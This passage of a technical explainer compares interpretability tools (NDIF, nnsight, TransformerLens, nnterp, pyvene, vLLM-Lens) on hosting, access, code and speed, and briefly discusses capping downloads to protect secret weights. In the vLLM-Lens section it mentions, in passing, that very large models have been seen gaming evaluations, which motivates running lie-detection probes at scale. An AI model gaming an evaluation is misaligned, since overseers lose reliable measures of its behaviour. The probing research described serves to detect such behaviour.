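The same page listed the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". "Hot" presumably means that the model is loaded and ready, and "warm" that the server needs some time to load it first. Limited memory would explain why the two larger models were not both hot. The H200 node has about 1,130 gigabytes, while Llama 405B needs 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and DeepSeek-R1 needs at least 670 even at 8 bits.

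The timings above assume that the model is already in memory. A user who requests a model that isn't loaded has to wait for it to load, just as they would on their own node.

In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also offers to load models other than those four on demand, including checkpoints (saved versions of a model, often from partway through its training). The examples given are the older GPT-J-6B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. On-demand loading is important because NDIF is meant to close the gap between the models researchers study and the best ones available, and the four models on the mid-2026 list all came out between July 2024 and January 2025.

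NDIF is free to use, but sources differ on who qualifies. NDIF's *Get Started* calls all the models "open for public use", while *The Fabric* restricts the NSF-funded hardware to people in education and research who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. lmprobe is a third-party tool for training probes, and its *Remote Execution* says that NDIF admits only users based in the US. The rule in *The Fabric* is probably the one to go by, because it is the most specific and comes from NDIF itself. Anyone can use nnsight on their own hardware. People who don't write code can run experiments on NDIF's models through Workbench, a web app.

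### eDIF, a European counterpart

Because the server software is open source, other institutions can run their own version. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report in *eDIF* on a trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They followed NDIF's installation guide on a server with eight A6000 GPUs, with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Between 12 May and 25 June 2025, they gave free access to 16 researchers from seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants.

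Three models took up most of the trial and together used all eight GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output needed five, an 8-billion-parameter one needed two, and GPT-2 Small needed one. Models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 Small occupied a whole 48-gigabyte GPU even though its weights take up less than a gigabyte. Heithoff and colleagues found that the GPUs were the main limit on the system, which used minimal CPU and ordinary memory.

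The server ran requests in order of arrival, and they reached more than 700 on one day in late June. It handled most of them but occasionally froze, and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed. Users also complained of long downloads when they saved activations, a delay that the Petals comparison avoided by returning only scores. They rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 on average. This rating is encouraging, but it comes from 16 volunteers who already worked on interpretability and had just received free computing time.

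Heithoff and colleagues also tried NDIF on a cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg with GPUs from AMD instead of Nvidia. The model code needed only small changes, but the cluster's rules were a bigger obstacle. Users get machines for a limited time, while NDIF is meant to keep models loaded around the clock. They also don't get the administrator-level access that NDIF's standard installation uses. A university that wants its own NDIF may therefore need to set aside dedicated machines, even if it already has a large cluster.

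The trial ended five days after the prerelease of nnsight 0.5, so its results probably reflect the older graph-based design. Some of the faults may no longer exist, and the newer design may have introduced others.

### Closed models

NDIF gives no access to the internals of closed models such as GPT or Claude, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They say it is technically feasible for a company to run the same kind of service itself and keep its weights secret, and they encourage vendors to do so.

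In his 2024 memo, Bau described how such an arrangement might protect a company's secrets. A neutral organisation could host the model, so outside developers would not have to show their data and methods to a potential competitor. The host could also cap the total amount of data leaving the server, so copying the weights would take months or years and be easy to notice.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits. To make stealing the weights take at least 100 days, the host would have to cap the data sent to all users combined at 20 gigabytes a day. That would be ample for patching experiments that return a few numbers each, but tight for researchers who collect activations in bulk.

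A cap on downloads works the same way whether users send graphs or Python code, as long as their code can't bypass it. A company with secret weights would find that condition much harder to accept than a host of open-weight models would. The company would need stronger isolation than the process separation NDIF describes, or a return to a restricted list of operations. It would also need a reason to offer this kind of access, which brings in no obvious revenue.

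## nnsight beside TransformerLens and other libraries, in benchmarks, courses and research

Anyone who runs experiments on NDIF has to use nnsight, directly or through a tool built on it. Researchers with their own GPUs can choose among several libraries. The main alternative is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains on the project page that open-source software at the time was good for running and training models but offered very little for examining their internals.

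### The Louvre experiment in TransformerLens

In the current version of TransformerLens, the patching experiment looks like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
name = "blocks.5.hook_out"

ending = " is located in the city of"
pos = -1 - len(bridge.tokenizer.tokenize(ending))

_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The Colosseum" + ending, names_filter=name)
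rome_state = cache[name][:, pos]

def patch(state, hook):
    state[:, pos] = rome_state
    return state

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks("The Louvre" + ending, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
print(bridge.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax(-1)))
```

`run_with_cache` runs the Colosseum prompt and returns the model's scores and a dictionary of activations. Without `names_filter`, the dictionary would hold every activation TransformerLens can reach. `patch` is a hook function much like the one in plain PyTorch, but `run_with_hooks` attaches it for one run and then removes it. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, hooks added in other ways can stay in place until the user clears them.

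The nnsight version does the patch in one line inside a trace, while TransformerLens needs a separate function. This difference hardly matters for a single patch, but it matters more when an experiment reads one layer, calculates something and changes another, because the TransformerLens code then has to pass values between several functions. TransformerLens is very convenient for standard experiments, though. One cached run of the Colosseum prompt can supply the states for all 32 layers, and the library includes ready-made code for sweeping a patch across layers and positions.

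Its other attraction is that names stay the same from model to model. `blocks.5.hook_out` is the output of the sixth layer in both Llama and GPT-2. nnsight keeps each model's own names, so the same layer is `model.model.layers[5]` in Llama and `model.transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2.

### Does TransformerLens still convert the weights?

It used to. Up to version 2, TransformerLens had its own implementation of a transformer and loaded each model's weights into it. By default it also rewrote the weights to make them easier to analyse. One of these steps, called folding, removes the scaling that a normalization module applies before the next calculation. If the normalized values are x, the module computes γx + β, with one learned γ and β for each number, and the next module multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds b. The two steps combine into one:

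W(γx + β) + b = (Wγ)x + (Wβ + b)

where Wγ means W with each column multiplied by its γ. TransformerLens could therefore store Wγ and Wβ + b as the new weights and drop γ and β without changing the model's output, apart from rounding.

Another step shifted all the final scores for a token by the same amount, so that they averaged zero. This changes neither the top token nor the gap between "Rome" and "Paris", so the Louvre experiment should come out the same, but the raw scores would differ from those in nnsight. A third step centred the weights that write to the hidden states. This changes the hidden states, so a probe trained on converted activations may not work on the original ones.

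Maintenance was the bigger problem. Each new architecture took significant work to add, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs, as Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, therefore wraps the original Hugging Face model, as nnsight does. An adapter for each architecture maps the model's own module names to the shared ones. TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 was released and now supports 48 architectures. It also now keeps the original weights by default.

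Users who want the old processing can call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends it for some analyses, including the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's hidden state into a next-token prediction. The call changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model, and calling it twice repeats the centring. The old loader, `HookedTransformer`, still works but is deprecated, and Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

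The usual description of the choice, consistent names in TransformerLens or the original model in nnsight, is therefore out of date. nnsight still supports a wider range of models, because it works with any PyTorch network, including one a researcher has just invented, whereas TransformerLens needs an adapter. TransformerLens 3.0 also launched without the old option for splitting a model across several GPUs, which made it a poor fit at the time for the 70-billion-parameter models that NDIF serves. Larson hoped to fix this within about three months.

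TransformerLens' new documentation is inconsistent on two points. According to the migration guide, old hook names will keep working without changes, but the compatibility page says they work only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also describes `attn.hook_out` both as the attention block's output and as the hidden state after that output has been added to it. Patching the block's output is a different experiment from patching the hidden state. The name in the script above avoids both problems.

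### nnterp: uniform names on top of nnsight

Before TransformerLens changed course, Clément Dumas of the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay had approached the problem from the other side. nnterp, which Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes as a lightweight wrapper, leaves nnsight to run the model and gives the modules standard names. The patch becomes `model.layers_output[5][:, pos] = rome_state` for every supported model:

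| | Output of layer 5 in Llama | Output of layer 5 in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight 0.8.4 | `model.model.layers[5].output` | `model.transformer.h[5].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | `model.layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

`layers_output` also always gives the hidden-state tensor, whether the underlying layer returns a tensor or a tuple. This matters because version 4.54 of Hugging Face's `transformers` library changed Llama and Qwen layers from returning tuples to returning tensors, which Dumas says caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

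The Louvre experiment shows how that can happen. The 2024 nnsight script runs both prompts as a batch and contains this line:

```python
layer.output[0][1, base_tok, :] = layer.output[0][0, edit_tok, :]
```

Once the layer returns a tensor, `output[0]` holds only the Colosseum prompt's states. These have two dimensions, so the three indices cause an error, which at least alerts the researcher to the problem. If the researcher leaves out the final colon, as PyTorch normally allows, the line runs but overwrites a single number in the Colosseum prompt's states and leaves the Louvre prompt unchanged. The model answers "Paris", and the researcher may conclude that layer 5 doesn't matter.

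nnterp tests each model as it loads. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the result, among other things, and Dumas reports that these tests caught the Hugging Face change on the first day. They are sanity checks, though, and can miss subtler faults. Access to attention probabilities is particularly fragile because it uses nnsight's `.source` feature, which depends on variable names inside the Hugging Face code.

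The nnterp paper gives both 16 and 21 as the number of supported architecture families, so model coverage is a little uncertain. In November 2025, Dumas was still exploring how to support NDIF. nnterp was built on nnsight's `LanguageModel` class, but nnsight's own examples now use `TransformersModel`, so it is worth checking which versions work together before starting a project.

### baukit, pyvene and the 2024 speed test

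baukit is an earlier library by David Bau, from 2022. It provides utilities for reading and editing activations in a model on the user's own machine. It suits small local experiments, but has no way of packaging an experiment to run on a remote server.

pyvene, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, works at a higher level. The user describes which activations to collect or overwrite in a configuration, and pyvene attaches the necessary hooks. That suits experiments that repeat the same kind of intervention many times. pyvene can also run on top of nnsight, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Wu for making this possible.

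In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared all three libraries with nnsight, using the same four-H100 machine and batch of 32 prompts as in their NDIF timings. These are some of the loading and patching times, in seconds:

| | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.53 | 0.352 | 0.220 | 0.073 |
| pyvene | 5.74 | 0.348 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
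| TransformerLens | 20.63 | 0.332 | 0.208 | 0.205 |
| nnsight | 5.99 | 0.335 | 0.227 | 0.073 |

On Llama, all four libraries took about a third of a second to patch, as you would expect, because nearly all the work is the model's own calculation. TransformerLens took about 15 seconds longer than nnsight to load the model, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attributed to converting the weights. They concluded that people running models on their own hardware should choose a library mainly for its usability, features and fit with their existing work.

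That is sensible advice, with one exception they don't discuss. TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others to patch GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though it was slightly faster than them on the two larger models.

The figures also come from older versions of both libraries. nnsight has since replaced its intervention graph with worker threads. TransformerLens no longer converts weights by default, so it probably loads faster now, but confirming that would require rerunning the test.

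### Reading activations during text generation

Patching a batch of short prompts takes one forward pass, but many safety experiments involve much more text. A researcher might have a model write thousands of answers and run a lie-detecting probe on each. For this work, the program that runs the model can matter more than the interpretability library. Hugging Face's `transformers` is flexible but slow at generating text for many prompts at once, while vLLM is built for it.

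vLLM-Lens, an open-source plugin hosted in the UK government's code repository, adds access to activations to vLLM. Its developers timed 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, saving the hidden states of one layer at every token. They found vLLM-Lens 8.1 times as fast as plain `transformers`, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM mode and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. By those figures, nnsight on vLLM was slower than `transformers` without nnsight, which defeats the purpose of using vLLM.

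However, they tested nnsight 0.6.3, and most of that gap probably came from faults the nnsight team was already fixing. In a provisional test of the corrected code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers also acknowledge that they tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the comparison. The 44.8-fold gap with TransformerLens may not hold more widely either, since it was measured on one model and one task.

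They also criticized the nnsight mode they tried for working with only one version of vLLM, which ruled out the newest models. It had recently gained the ability to split each layer across GPUs, but could not yet place different layers on different GPUs, a common way of spreading a model over several machines. On several machines, it ran out of memory with small models and little more than 100 samples. NDIF still lists vLLM among the systems that nnsight 0.8.4 supports but gives no speeds, so it is worth testing a small sample before a large run.

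The developers also found nnsight's intervention graph hard to debug, which is a fair complaint about the older design. Version 0.6.3 no longer builds such a graph, so they were either remembering an earlier release or using the old name for the new design.

vLLM-Lens can handle very large models. On 16 H100s, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples in under four and a half minutes with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Its developers wanted this scale because researchers had seen some behaviours, such as gaming an evaluation, in very large models but not in smaller ones.

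But vLLM-Lens offers far fewer operations. It can read the hidden states that pass between layers and push the model towards some behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to those states. Working with anything inside an attention block needs extra code. For the Louvre experiment, nnsight or TransformerLens would be easier to use. For running a finished probe over thousands of long answers, vLLM-Lens is clearly better if the researcher has the hardware.

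### The ARENA exercises

Many newcomers learn about these libraries through ARENA, a course for people who want to do technical AI safety research. The course teaches TransformerLens in its introduction to mechanistic interpretability and in its exercises on indirect object identification, the task used in the 2024 speed test. It introduces nnsight in a set of exercises on function vectors.

A function vector is an activation that represents a task. When a model is given several pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", it must represent somewhere in its hidden states that the task is to produce an opposite. The exercises follow a paper in which Bau's group extracted such a vector and inserted it into a run on a different prompt, to see whether the model would then perform the task without examples.

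Callum McDougall, who wrote these exercises, explains in *How ARENA course material gets made* that they also serve as an introduction to nnsight. Students first extract a vector from one forward pass and patch it into another, as in the Louvre experiment, but the vector represents a task instead of a landmark. They then rewrite their code to do both in a single pass. McDougall added that step after finding that nnsight allowed it, and drew a diagram to distinguish the two versions.

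Students are also most likely to run into nnsight's change of design at the single-pass step. The exercises predate version 0.5, and in the worker-thread design described above, sharing a value between two invokes generally requires a barrier. A student following an old copy of the exercises with a new version of nnsight could therefore get an error unrelated to function vectors.

The exercises use GPT-J-6B, which takes up about 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A student with a large enough GPU can run it locally without NDIF. Others can use NDIF, but should first check that the model is running there.

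The course changed considerably in early 2026. *New ARENA material* announced exercises on linear probes, attribution graphs and several other topics, along with a new chapter on alignment science. The function-vector exercises remain, now as section 1.3.2. Building a transformer from scratch is the only prerequisite recommended for all the new material, though the introduction that teaches TransformerLens is useful for some of it. Students can therefore get through much of the course without nnsight. In the attribution-graph exercises, they write their own hooks before using a specialised library, so they see what such tools do for them.

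The announcement suggests that students use language models to get through the exercises faster. According to the announcement, the course is still worth having partly because someone has tested each notebook, which spares students from broken imports and outdated library versions. This testing is useful because nnsight's syntax has changed often.

### Large models, small models and usage counts

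The libraries also reflect different views of how large a model useful research needs. Nanda writes on TransformerLens' project page that mechanistic interpretability doesn't need large models or much computing power, and that a small model in an online notebook is enough for many important problems. The page lists research that includes a study of how a four-layer model completes Python documentation. NDIF is motivated by the concern that findings from small models may not carry over to more capable ones.

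The two views are compatible. A small model is better for working out a mechanism in detail, because it is practical to test every part of it. Researchers can then check whether the finding holds in a large model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code to show what experiments users can write for large models, but they don't report findings from it. One script trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Llama-3.1-70B on 100 copies of a blank prompt, each with "Paris" as the right answer. Another trains a probe on Llama-3.1-405B to predict the second layer's output from the first layer's. The script sets the probe's input to 4,096 numbers per token, which is the width of the 8B model. The 405B model uses 16,384, so the user would have to change that line before the script could run.

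It is harder to say how much research depends on nnsight or NDIF. Package downloads are the easiest figure to find, but they count installations, not people. Someone who rents a new machine every day may install nnsight each time, automated tests install it repeatedly, and anyone who installs nnterp needs nnsight too. Downloads also don't show whether a user ever sent anything to NDIF, because people use the same package with or without it.

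Citations are similarly hard to interpret. NDIF asks nnsight users to cite the paper that introduced both tools, so a citation may come from someone who used NDIF on a 405-billion-parameter model or someone who used nnsight with GPT-2 on a laptop. It may also come from someone who used neither and mentioned them as related work.

Counts of requests to the server measure remote use, but they depend heavily on how people write their code, since a session can bundle dozens of requests into one. A small group can also send hundreds of requests in a day, as happened in the eDIF trial.

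Any of these figures could still show whether interest is rising or falling, as long as users' habits stay roughly the same. To find out whether NDIF is closing the gap between the models researchers study and the best ones available, someone would have to read the papers and record which model each one used, where it ran, and whether the researchers could have run it without NDIF.
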